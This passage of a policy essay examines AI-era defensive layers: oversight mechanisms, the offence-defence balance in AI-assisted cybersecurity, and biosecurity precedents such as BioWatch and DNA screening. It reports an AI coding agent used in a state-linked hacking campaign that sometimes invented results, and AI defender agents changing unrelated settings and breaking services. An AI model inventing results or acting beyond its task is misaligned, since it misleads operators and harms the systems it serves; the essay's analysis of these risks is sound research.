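Requiring several keys adds little protection if every holder answers to the same minister. Even with independent holders, the effect depends on what happens when one does not sign. Under Buterin's scheme, AI hardware stops unless all three bodies sign every week. If each body independently failed to sign in 1 per cent of weeks, through error or bad faith, the hardware would stop in about 3 per cent of weeks and would have a 79 per cent chance of stopping at least once in a given year. If two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 1.5 per cent, but two captured bodies could then keep the hardware running in an emergency. In a defensive layer, a missing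 signature should mostly prevent grave actions, not shut the system down. The layer could still pause a suspicious agent at once and need signatures only to extend the pause or apply it widely.

The web already has a good example of public logs. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, and browsers now expect them to record their certificates in public logs that nobody can secretly edit. In 2015 these logs exposed certificates for Google's domain that the security company Symantec had issued without Google's permission. A defensive layer could log each action by immediately publishing a hash, a short code computed from the full record, and then publishing the record itself a month later. Anyone could then recompute the hash to check that the owner hadn't altered the record, and attackers would learn little in the meantime.

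Courts work less well in secret. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, usually after hearing only the government. Its chief judge said the court had more influence than its rejections suggest, because it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications in one three-month period. Such a court would be more useful if an independent lawyer argued for the people affected. Appeals need openness too, because Ibrahim couldn't correct a mistake that the government wouldn't let her see.

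An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether to renew a power, but they can't decide well if they don't know how officials use it. Congress repeatedly renewed the law behind the NSA's phone records programme while the programme was secret. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013, and opponents used the law's next expiry date, in 2015, as leverage to end the bulk collection. An expiry date therefore works best if an auditor has to report on how the power is used before that date.

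The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board worked well as an auditor in 2014 because it could read classified files and publish its conclusions. But in January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, which left it without a quorum. An auditor of a defensive layer would need funding and terms of office that the layer's owner can't cut, and the right to test the layer as well as read its documents.

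Defences that users run themselves depend least on anyone's good behaviour. If a hospital holds its own copy of the detector and rules, an owner who turns hostile can stop sending updates but can't read the hospital's records or disconnect its machines. The hospital can also change suppliers if it can export its logs and settings in a format another product can read. It still needs people who can run the system, and a hospital that can't afford them will probably go back to a vendor that can read its records and disconnect its machines.

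## Does defence have the advantage in computer security?

A defensive layer is worth more if attackers would otherwise win easily, and less if ordinary security work already stops most of them. How easily they win depends on the offence-defence balance, a term from military studies. People often use it loosely for whichever side seems stronger, but it is a ratio of costs. For a defender who spends *D*, it compares that sum with the least an attacker has to spend:

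balance = *D* ÷ (smallest attacker spending that achieves a chosen level of success)

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define the balance as the defender's spending divided by what an attacker must spend to succeed. If a company spends £1 million on security and a gang can still break in for £100,000, the balance is 10, which strongly favours attack. Defence-dominance means a balance of 1 or less. They point out that the ratio applies only to a particular attacker with a particular aim. The balance between a company and spies who want its designs may differ a lot from the balance between the same company and a gang that will take money from anyone. Older definitions assumed that the ratio stays the same as budgets grow, so that if $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, $6 million will just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue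 that this assumption is often wrong.

The balance between attack and defence also differs from one stage of the work to the next. Defenders have to find flaws, write fixes, get every user to install them, and notice intruders who get in anyway. A software company usually finds and fixes the flaws, but its customers have to install the fixes, so they can remain exposed even if the company does its part very well.

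### When more spending favours the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model covers the search for flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*. A flaw becomes a zero-day if attackers find it and defenders don't. The expected number of zero-days is:

zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The attackers find *A* flaws, and each has a (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* chance of being one the defenders missed. The table shows this for a program with 100 flaws, where each unit of effort finds one flaw.

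| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one zero-day | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

If there are 100 flaws to find and each side finds only 10, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use nearly all of its discoveries. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws. After that, the growing overlap leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws, and with none once the defender has found all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion, because a small army leaves gaps along a border that a large enough army can fill.

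The trend turns in the defender's favour at 50 flaws, but defence-dominance comes much later. When the defender has found 90 flaws, an attacker can still expect to find a zero-day with a ninth of the defender's effort. If one zero-day is enough to do serious harm, the defender has to find 99 flaws to reach defence-dominance.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that developers add no new flaws during the contest, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until nothing is left to find. Relaxing the first assumption would help defenders. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders can fix a flaw that both know about.

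More generally, Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together sufficient for the reversal. First, a defender who fully covers a weak point must be safe there. Second, enough spending must cover every weak point. Third, at lower spending, attackers must be able to find a gap. Fourth, a single gap must be enough for some success. They doubt a warship under missile attack meets the second condition, since interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to cover the whole sky.

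Software may not meet the second condition either, because developers keep adding code. Suppose they add 10 flaws a month, and the defender then finds and fixes a constant share of all the flaws present. The number left after each month's fixes settles at 90 if that share is a tenth, 10 if it is half, and about one if it is nine tenths. But AI may also increase the number of flaws added each month, perhaps considerably. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little coding skill now use it to create software that ends up in company systems.

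The first condition fails wherever users are slow to install fixes, because flaws that the defender has fixed remain usable on their machines. Suppose attackers find 10 of the 100 flaws themselves and learn of others only from published fixes. If the defender finds 90 flaws instead of 10, the number that attackers can use against an up-to-date machine falls from nine to one, but the number they can use against a machine without the fixes rises from 19 to 91. In practice attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so the real harm should be much smaller. Still, better searching by a software company can, at least in principle, leave the customers who are slowest to install fixes worse off.

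### What Project Glasswing changed

The best evidence on this question comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The model could find and exploit software flaws far better than any public model at the time. The 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. Anthropic chose them because many others depend on their operating systems, browsers, networks and cloud services. It already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models.

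*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws disclosed by these 13 organisations with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. Russian firms provide only a minor check, since nine of them contributed just ten flaws. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing organisations' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent. Each had been disclosing about 29 flaws a month, so this is about 36 more. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase wasn't made up of trivial ones. Flaws credited to the average organisation's own staff rose from about four a month to 32. The effect disappeared when Mosk repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier.

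Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and had no access to Mythos, seem to have shifted to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on Glasswing organisations' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies that never had the model, though part of the decline in reports may have begun before the launch.

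The comparison is imperfect, mainly because Anthropic picked the firms. Chinese firms are smaller and disclose far fewer flaws, and national rules require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days. They also had their own AI models, so the study measures the benefit of Mythos over weaker AI rather than over no AI. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent, and the evidence for it was weaker. However, that comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access, and most of the rise in disclosures came later.

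More disclosures could have given attackers more to work with, but they exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share was 1.4 per cent before the launch and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Most of this fall may reflect the larger number of disclosures. If attackers had exploited as many flaws as before while disclosures rose by 120 per cent, the share would have fallen to about 0.65 per cent, a drop of nearly 0.8 points. Mosk calls the fall suggestive and finds no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to the large firms outside China. Exploitation is so rare that the study could rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

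The number of zero-days did not fall either, though we would expect it to if defenders were reaching flaws before attackers. Mosk notes that, before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in these months, so the number could still fall. For now, the evidence suggests only that these firms removed many flaws that attackers were not using, and that disclosing them does not seem to have caused a wave of attacks.

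Mosk could see when a company released a fix but not whether anyone installed it. Patching is slow, so many machines probably still had these flaws when the study ended.

Attackers also had weaker models for most of this period. Mosk cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models did about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. That lead may be short. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July with downloadable weights, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In April, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step test in three of ten. Defenders with early access have to use those months to find flaws and get the fixes onto people's machines.

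### Fixing is harder to check than finding

Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimated increase comes to about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 organisations. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but at that rate it would take almost two years to disclose 10,000 flaws. The companies took no longer than before to fix flaws that one large outside programme reported to them, so any backlog is probably among the flaws they found themselves.

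AI can write fixes too. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched for and patched flaws in real open-source programs, where the organisers had planted some for them to find. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA originally reported 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task. After the contest, DARPA paid finalists to work on important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found another 83 flaws by March 2026.

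These totals combine the work of seven systems, so a customer who bought one would probably get less. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK* and found that reliability mattered as much as clever methods. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and two strong ones stopped working partway through. Not all the planted flaws were difficult to find. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, could find 34 of the 63. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing couldn't, mostly by using language models to interpret the code.

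Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler repair agents built on a Claude model from early 2025. They gave each agent an input that triggered the flaw, then automatically checked that the patched program still worked and that the input no longer broke it. Two people reviewed the patches that passed and judged 38 per cent of one agent's and 46 per cent of the other's to be wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. For example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions in a loop that could otherwise run forever.

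The finalists' systems were different and newer models are much better, so these error rates are probably out of date. But an attacker can still prove that a flaw is real by crashing the program, whereas no single test proves that a patch is right. So defenders need more human review at the fixing stage than attackers do, and that review is slow.

### A contest in which the definition decides the winner

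In a direct contest between AI attackers and defenders, the result depended heavily on what counted as a successful defence. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own, all running Claude Sonnet 4.

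| What counts as success | Share of 46 team runs |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| The defender fixes at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| The defender fixes a flaw and keeps all services available | 23.9% |
| The defender does both and no attacker gets in | 15.2% |

Defenders had a clear lead when they only had to fix one flaw, but the lead disappeared when they also had to keep the machine's services running. Under the strictest definition of success, attackers succeeded more often, though chance could explain the difference. The 46 runs are too few to show that the sides were equal, since the results are compatible with anything from a small lead for defenders to a lead of about 30 percentage points for attackers.

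In 14 of the 25 runs in which a defending agent fixed something, it failed to keep full availability. The agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote log-in. This is a small-scale autoimmune failure that counting only patches would have missed.

The contest was also unlike most real attacks. Defenders started with the administrator's password, while attackers had only an address and 15 minutes. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. Current models are also far more capable at both attack and defence. The study's most useful lesson is therefore that a buyer who hears that an AI defender fixes half of all flaws should ask how often the machine still works afterwards.

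### Catching intruders who get in

Attackers need only one flaw to enter a network, but they usually have to take many more steps before they can cause serious harm, and the defender needs to notice only one of these. If a defender had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, it would detect an attacker who completed all of them about 81 per cent of the time. However, long harmless jobs also set off more false alarms, and such jobs far outnumber attacks.

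AI attackers may be easier to notice than skilled humans, at least for now. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed in March 2026 that current models' activity tends to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Defenders could lose this advantage quickly, because attackers can train or instruct a model to be quieter.

The outcome also depends on who is able to detect an attack. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It succeeded in only a few cases and sometimes invented results, so its operators had to check them. Anthropic detected the campaign because the agent ran on its service. If the group had used a downloaded model, detection would have depended on the targets. At least two of the organisations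 that Anthropic's own models broke into did not notice.

### Organisations that can't keep up

The evidence from Glasswing comes from some of the richest and most skilled defenders in the world. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most organisations are nothing like them. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity after the password), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

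Many of these organisations have survived so far because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. An attack pays when:

chance of success × expected gain > cost of trying

Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 5 per cent chance of producing a £10,000 ransom, so it is worth £500 on average. A criminal who would have to spend £2,000 worth of time on the attack will leave the clinic alone. The National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full AI attempt at a simulated company network at about £65, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. At that price the clinic is worth attacking, even though its security hasn't got worse. Fear of arrest may still deter some criminals, but the shortage of skilled attackers will protect the clinic much less.

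In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the advantage shifts to defence when both sides invest heavily, so it won't help a defender who doesn't respond. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to invest more while many victims spend little until after a damaging attack. AI tools don't solve this by themselves, because somebody still has to install them, act on their findings and test the fixes on old systems.

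The strongest counterargument is that small organisations don't have to do all the work themselves. If a clinic uses an online records service and phones that update automatically, its suppliers' security teams protect much of what it has. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the large companies' investment reaches customers this way, but note that many customers also run their own software and systems. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as missing patches and default passwords. So basic precautions still work, but trailing-edge organisations are the most likely to lack them.

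Mosk's results don't settle this argument, because they are counts of exploited flaws, not victims. Attackers could use the same few flaws against ten times as many clinics without changing that count.

### How hardening changes the contest

Defenders who search for flaws and fix them are in a race with attackers, but hardening can remove whole classes of flaws from that race. The best-known example is memory errors. In older languages such as C, a program can read or write beyond the end of a list, or use memory it has already given up. Attackers can often use such a mistake to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by checking the code before it runs and checking each list position as it runs. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 crashed Windows because a check on a list position was missing. A memory-safe language would have added the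 check, though the program would still have needed a safe way to continue after the check failed.

Mosk classifies 36 per cent of the Glasswing organisations' flaws as memory-safety flaws, compared with 17 per cent of all published flaws. AI finds memory-safety flaws most easily because an automatic tool can confirm them, so a company that removes them deprives an AI attacker of its easiest targets.

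In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, hardening lowers *N*, the number of flaws in a program. Suppose each side has enough effort to find 20 flaws. With 100 flaws, the attacker expects 16 zero-days. With 64, the attacker still expects about 14, but with 25 the number falls to four, and with 20 the defender finds every flaw. So hardening has its largest effect when it leaves few enough flaws for the defender to find nearly all of them. In reality, the remaining flaws would be harder for both sides to find.

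Companies can get much of the benefit of memory-safe languages without rewriting all their old code. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent, largely because its developers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. Code tends to contain fewer undiscovered flaws as it ages, because people find and fix them, so it makes sense to start with new code. AI could speed up rewriting the old code, but a translation can introduce new mistakes, so the owner would need to test it as carefully as any other large update.

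Formal verification goes further. Developers write down exactly what a program must and must not do, then produce a mathematical proof that the code meets those requirements, and a computer checks the proof. Researchers in Australia did this in 2009 for seL4, an operating system core with roughly 10,000 lines of code, and it took them about 20 person-years. Wireshark, one of the programs in DARPA's contest, has 4.9 million lines, by Zhang and colleagues' count. AI may greatly reduce the work such proofs require. Writing proofs is also a safer use of AI than letting an agent judge who is hostile, because the checker rejects a bad proof however convincing the AI's explanation is.

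A proof covers only the requirements the developers wrote down. If they left out the rule that one patient must not see another's records, a program that shows them could still pass verification. Neither verified code nor a memory-safe language stops an intruder who has a stolen password. Mosk found that more complex flaws, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much under Glasswing as those a machine can confirm, so there are plenty left for AI to find.

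Hardening particularly helps poorly resourced organisations, because they don't need to install patches for flaws that were never in the product. But they have to get the hardened product first, and a hospital may keep using a scanner with old software for 15 years because a new one is so expensive.

### Where defence-dominance is plausible

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by more than 100 experts and published in February, said it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Glasswing has since provided better evidence on finding flaws, but which side has the advantage still depends on who is defending and at what stage.

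Defence-dominance is most plausible when a large software company is searching for flaws, sees new models before attackers do, and works on hardened code that changes slowly. Such a company might find nearly every flaw an attacker could, because it has the source code, which outsiders often lack, and can search before release. But Mosk found no fall in zero-days, so nobody has yet shown that any company has reached this point.

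Fixing flaws could also come to favour large companies if AI gets better at checking patches, but for now human review limits how fast flaws can be fixed. Defenders have the advantage in installing patches where the supplier controls the machine or can update it automatically, as with browsers, phones and cloud services. Almost everywhere else, attackers have the advantage because they move much faster than most organisations patch. Faster automatic updates would narrow that gap, but rushed patches could cause outages.

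Detection is the hardest stage to judge. Defenders get many chances to notice an intruder, and today's AI attackers are noisy, but no study described here compares the resources needed to catch them with the resources they need to hide. Defenders may well have the advantage at a company with staff on call at weekends, but they don't at a clinic where nobody reads the alerts.

A defensive layer would therefore add least at the companies best able to run one, because they can find flaws, fix them and install the patches themselves. It could add most in places such as hospitals with old equipment, where patches come late or never and the software can't be hardened soon. But wrongly disconnecting a machine also does the most harm in these places, and they have the fewest people to notice and reverse the mistake. A layer for them should start with measures that don't depend on recognising an attacker,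 such as keeping old machines off the open internet and blocking every connection they don't need.

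## What biosecurity shows about permanent defences

Biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous organisms, has better examples of how permanent defences age than computer security, where few defences have run unchanged for long enough to show this. Since 2003, the United States has sampled the air of its big cities for signs of a biological attack, and many DNA manufacturers have checked their customers' orders since the 2000s. Vaccination has a much longer record, which includes some serious accidents.

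### BioWatch

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. President George W. Bush announced BioWatch, a network of air samplers, in January 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had it running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days. By 2015 it had about 600 samplers in more than 30 areas, according to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements*, a report published that year by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

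Each sampler draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. A technician then collects the filter and takes it to a laboratory, which takes up to four hours. Staff there spend up to eight more hours testing it for the DNA of five organisms that a terrorist might use. They use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. They first run one test for each organism. If one is positive, they run several more for other stretches of that organism's DNA, and if those are positive too, the laboratory declares an alert. The alert comes 12 to 36 hours after the organism reached the filter.

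BioWatch monitors all the time, but it does not trigger a response automatically. After a detection, a local committee of health officials and emergency services consults federal agencies and decides whether the public is in danger and what to do. Leaving these decisions to people is the cautious way to build a defensive layer.

### 149 alerts and no attacks

BioWatch produced 149 alerts between 2003 and 2014, and investigators linked none of them to an attack or a threat to public health. If 600 samplers had each supplied one filter a day for those 12 years, the laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters, and about one in 18,000 would have caused a false alert. The true rate was somewhat higher because the network started smaller, but it was still several times lower than the 0.05 per cent that Anthropic measured for its two-stage filter. BioWatch's precision was nevertheless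 zero because there was no attack to detect, which is the extreme case of the base-rate calculation. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) notes that terrorists since 2001 have only experimented with crude, low-lethality weapons.

All 149 alerts came from the tests for two organisms. Most involved *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. It has harmless relatives in the environment, and before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common they were. The Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012) reports that the Pentagon had set up a group of scientists to measure how often such germs occur naturally, but officials disbanded it in the rush to deploy.

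Repeating the test didn't help much, because a harmless relative can share several stretches of DNA with the dangerous species. For years the laboratories also took both rounds of tests from the same set. In 2011 and 2012 DHS brought in a different set for the first round, made the threshold for a positive result stricter, and added tests that tell harmful from harmless *Francisella*. There were no more alerts through the end of 2014. GAO thinks the changes may explain this but notes that the yearly number of alerts had always varied a lot. A stricter threshold also makes it easier to miss the dangerous species. The problem isn't permanently solved, because bacteria keep evolving and new harmless relatives will appear.

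The Los Angeles Times describes one of these alerts. On the last day of the 2008 Democratic convention in Denver, hours before Barack Obama was due to speak to 80,000 people, a sampler beside the media trucks tested positive for tularemia. Officials feared that technicians in protective suits would cause a panic, so they decided to take more samples without conspicuous gear. It took them six hours to conclude that the alarm was false. In Houston in 2003, DHS told the city's health director not to tell doctors which disease she was looking for, which made it harder to check whether anybody had it. In 2005, after samplers on the National Mall in Washington tested positive, six days passed before federal scientists began to alert hospitals, and by then many of the people who had been there that weekend had gone home.

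By July 2012 no state or local official had ever ordered an evacuation or handed out medicines because of a BioWatch alert. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who would send the medicines, had told the White House that they would wait for follow-up tests. Waiting was sensible given BioWatch's record, but it used up the time the system was supposed to save.

DHS denied that the alarms were false. The tests had found DNA from something in the air, so in its view the system had worked. In 2004, a few months after the Houston alerts, a senior official told Congress that BioWatch had analysed over half a million samples without a false alarm. The owner of an AI layer could likewise deny that an alarm was false whenever a harmless agent matched a suspicious pattern. A count of false alarms is useful only if it includes every alarm raised when there was no threat.

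### Was it worth the money?

BioWatch had cost $1.6 billion by 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019), and its 2015 budget was nearly $87 million. That isn't obviously too much. If an early warning would save 1,000 lives in a large attack and society values each life at $10 million, the system would pay for itself by catching one such attack every 115 years.

Gary Rasicot, then the acting head of the DHS office that ran BioWatch, told Congress that modelling showed a warning could reduce casualties by 75 per cent, because people would get medicines sooner. That estimate assumes that BioWatch would detect the attack and that officials would act. DHS told GAO that the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but DHS had never set performance requirements to check this against. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city as a test, so the evidence came from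 sealed chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models. DHS had not combined these results into one estimate.

According to the National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), BioWatch can give a useful warning only if the attack is a large airborne release in a city with samplers, at least one sampler is in its path, and the organism is one the system tests for. The committee doubted that an alert alone would ever justify action. It saw ordinary disease surveillance by doctors and laboratories as broader and more flexible, because it can detect illness from many causes. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense considers it far more likely that sick people arriving at hospitals would reveal an attack well before BioWatch did. A network like BioWatch's, with mostly outdoor samplers, would probably have missed the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters.

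DHS's first attempt to replace BioWatch was an automatic laboratory in a box that would have given results within six hours. Federal News Network reports that the project's estimated cost rose from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion, and DHS cancelled it in 2014. The second attempt would have used machine learning to spot unusual readings from air sensors. GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) warns that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce sensor signals like those from a biological weapon, and that nobody had used such algorithms for this purpose in a city. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department then paused the program. *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) reports that DHS tried again in September 2026, with a prize for AI that detects and identifies biological threats.

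Meanwhile, the original method continues. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offers $35 million for work that includes collecting filters from over 600 samplers every day of the year. Al Mauroni, who has followed American biodefence for two decades, argues in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026) that Congress would not pay to improve BioWatch. Nobody wanted to close it either, he says, because somebody would have been blamed for a real attack that it might have caught. He also thinks it is ridiculous to judge the country's safety by its air samplers, since they are only one part of its preparations.

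### Screening DNA orders

Biologists usually order long pieces of DNA from companies that make them to a given sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. They usually also compare the protein that the DNA would produce, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

The software flags an order if it resembles something on the list, and a biologist then reviews it. Many flagged genes are ordinary ones that a dangerous bacterium shares with harmless relatives, the same problem BioWatch had. If the gene is worrying, the company asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. It can then fill the order, refuse it or tell the police. A laboratory that studies vaccines may have an excellent reason to order part of a virus, so the company can often use the customer's identity to decide when the sequence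 isn't enough.

Companies publish few figures on how many harmless orders they flag. People in the industry have usually estimated that a few per cent of orders or less need human review, and that nearly all of those are legitimate. Suppose a company receives a million orders a year, flags 1 per cent of them and spends half an hour reviewing each flagged order. The reviews would take 5,000 hours a year, or the work of about three full-time biologists. A false alarm causes only a short delay and a few questions. An imprecise detector is therefore much better suited to screening orders than to sampling air, where an alarm might empty a stadium.

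The main weakness of DNA synthesis screening is that customers can go elsewhere. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, requires its members to screen orders and has said that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. An attacker can look for a supplier in the remaining 20 per cent, so screening 80 per cent of capacity doesn't stop 80 per cent of attackers. Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let users avoid both suppliers and screening, unless manufacturers build the check into the machines.

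Coverage can also be worse in practice than on paper. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test, done with the FBI's knowledge, in which they ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. No single piece was dangerous, and some suppliers might have been stricter if the customer hadn't been a real biosecurity organisation. But a supplier that checks each order on its own can't tell what the same customer has bought from other suppliers.

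### Proteins that the lists did not contain

Screening by resemblance, like all signature detection, can miss threats that don't resemble known ones, and AI can now design proteins that work like a natural one but have different sequences. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft, together with DNA companies and makers of screening software, published a study of this problem in *Science*. Working only on computers, they used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran the sequences through four screening programs.

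The programs recognised the natural proteins well but varied widely on the altered ones, with the weakest flagging fewer than a quarter. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing anything. After the fix, the programs flagged about 72 per cent of the altered sequences on average, and about 97 per cent of those that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

The 97 per cent figure is more relevant because a protein that no longer works is not a threat. But that figure depends on a computer's prediction of which proteins would work, and the team made none of them to check. Even if the prediction is right, about three in 100 of the most worrying designs would get through, and an attacker can produce thousands. The design tools will also keep improving, so the fix will need replacing, as antivirus rules do.

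The team's handling of the details contrasts with the secrecy over the cryptography findings of December 2026. The published paper left out the most sensitive data and methods. An independent organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, keeps them and decides which researchers may see them. Outside researchers can therefore check the results without anyone putting the material online.

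### Rules with gaps

Screening has been voluntary for most of its history. The US government published guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The requirement would not have covered buyers with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new policy. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory, but the proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which often takes more than a year.

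A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders would remove the price advantage of those that don't. It would help most if it covered every supplier and every benchtop DNA synthesiser, and if regulators sent test orders to check compliance. One country's law wouldn't be enough, because DNA is easy to post abroad.

### When the defence caused the harm

On 12 April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contained virus killed with formaldehyde. In some batches from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, the virus was still alive. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist who wrote a history of the case, counts 51 vaccinated children who were permanently paralysed and five who died. The children also infected people who had never received the vaccine, of whom five died and 113 were paralysed, more than two thirds of all those paralysed.

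The vaccine had passed one of the largest medical trials in history, but the doses in that trial came from two other companies. The government had made those companies prove they could produce a long run of safe batches, but dropped this requirement when it licensed the vaccine for sale. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found live virus in samples from Cutter, and her superiors did not act on her finding. McAfee's faulty update got through in a similar way, after a change to the company's test environment.

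Cutter withdrew its polio vaccine 15 days after it was licensed. Doctors had noticed the pattern quickly, partly because the paralysis often began in the injected arm. The government suspended the programme, tightened production and testing, and started again. In 1952, the worst year, polio had paralysed about 21,000 Americans. By 1962 there were fewer than 1,000 cases of any severity. Cutter's vaccine led to 164 cases of permanent paralysis, less than 1 per cent of the number paralysed in 1952.

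The 1976 swine flu campaign is harder to defend, because it prevented nothing, as the virus never spread beyond the army base where it was found. In February the new influenza virus killed a soldier at the base, Fort Dix in New Jersey, and infected over 200 others. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government began vaccinating in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. It stopped in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the body's own nerves. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. Around 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died, though some of them would probably have developed it anyway.

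The 1918 pandemic killed about 0.65 per cent of Americans. The same death rate among the 45 million people vaccinated against swine flu in 1976 would have meant nearly 300,000 deaths. If the vaccine had prevented half of them, a campaign that killed 30 people would have been worthwhile at any chance of such a pandemic above about one in 5,000, and officials thought the chance was much higher. Their mistake was to treat producing the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. They could have made the vaccine, stored it near the clinics and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else, an approach that Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour. Waiting would have delayed vaccination by some days if the pandemic had come, but by October there had been no sign of one for months.

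These accidents caused far less harm than vaccination has prevented. A 2024 study in *The Lancet*, led by the World Health Organization, estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases had saved 154 million lives since 1974. This figure comes from a model, but only an enormous error would change the comparison. Vaccination's record is so good partly because accidents like Cutter's led to stricter testing.

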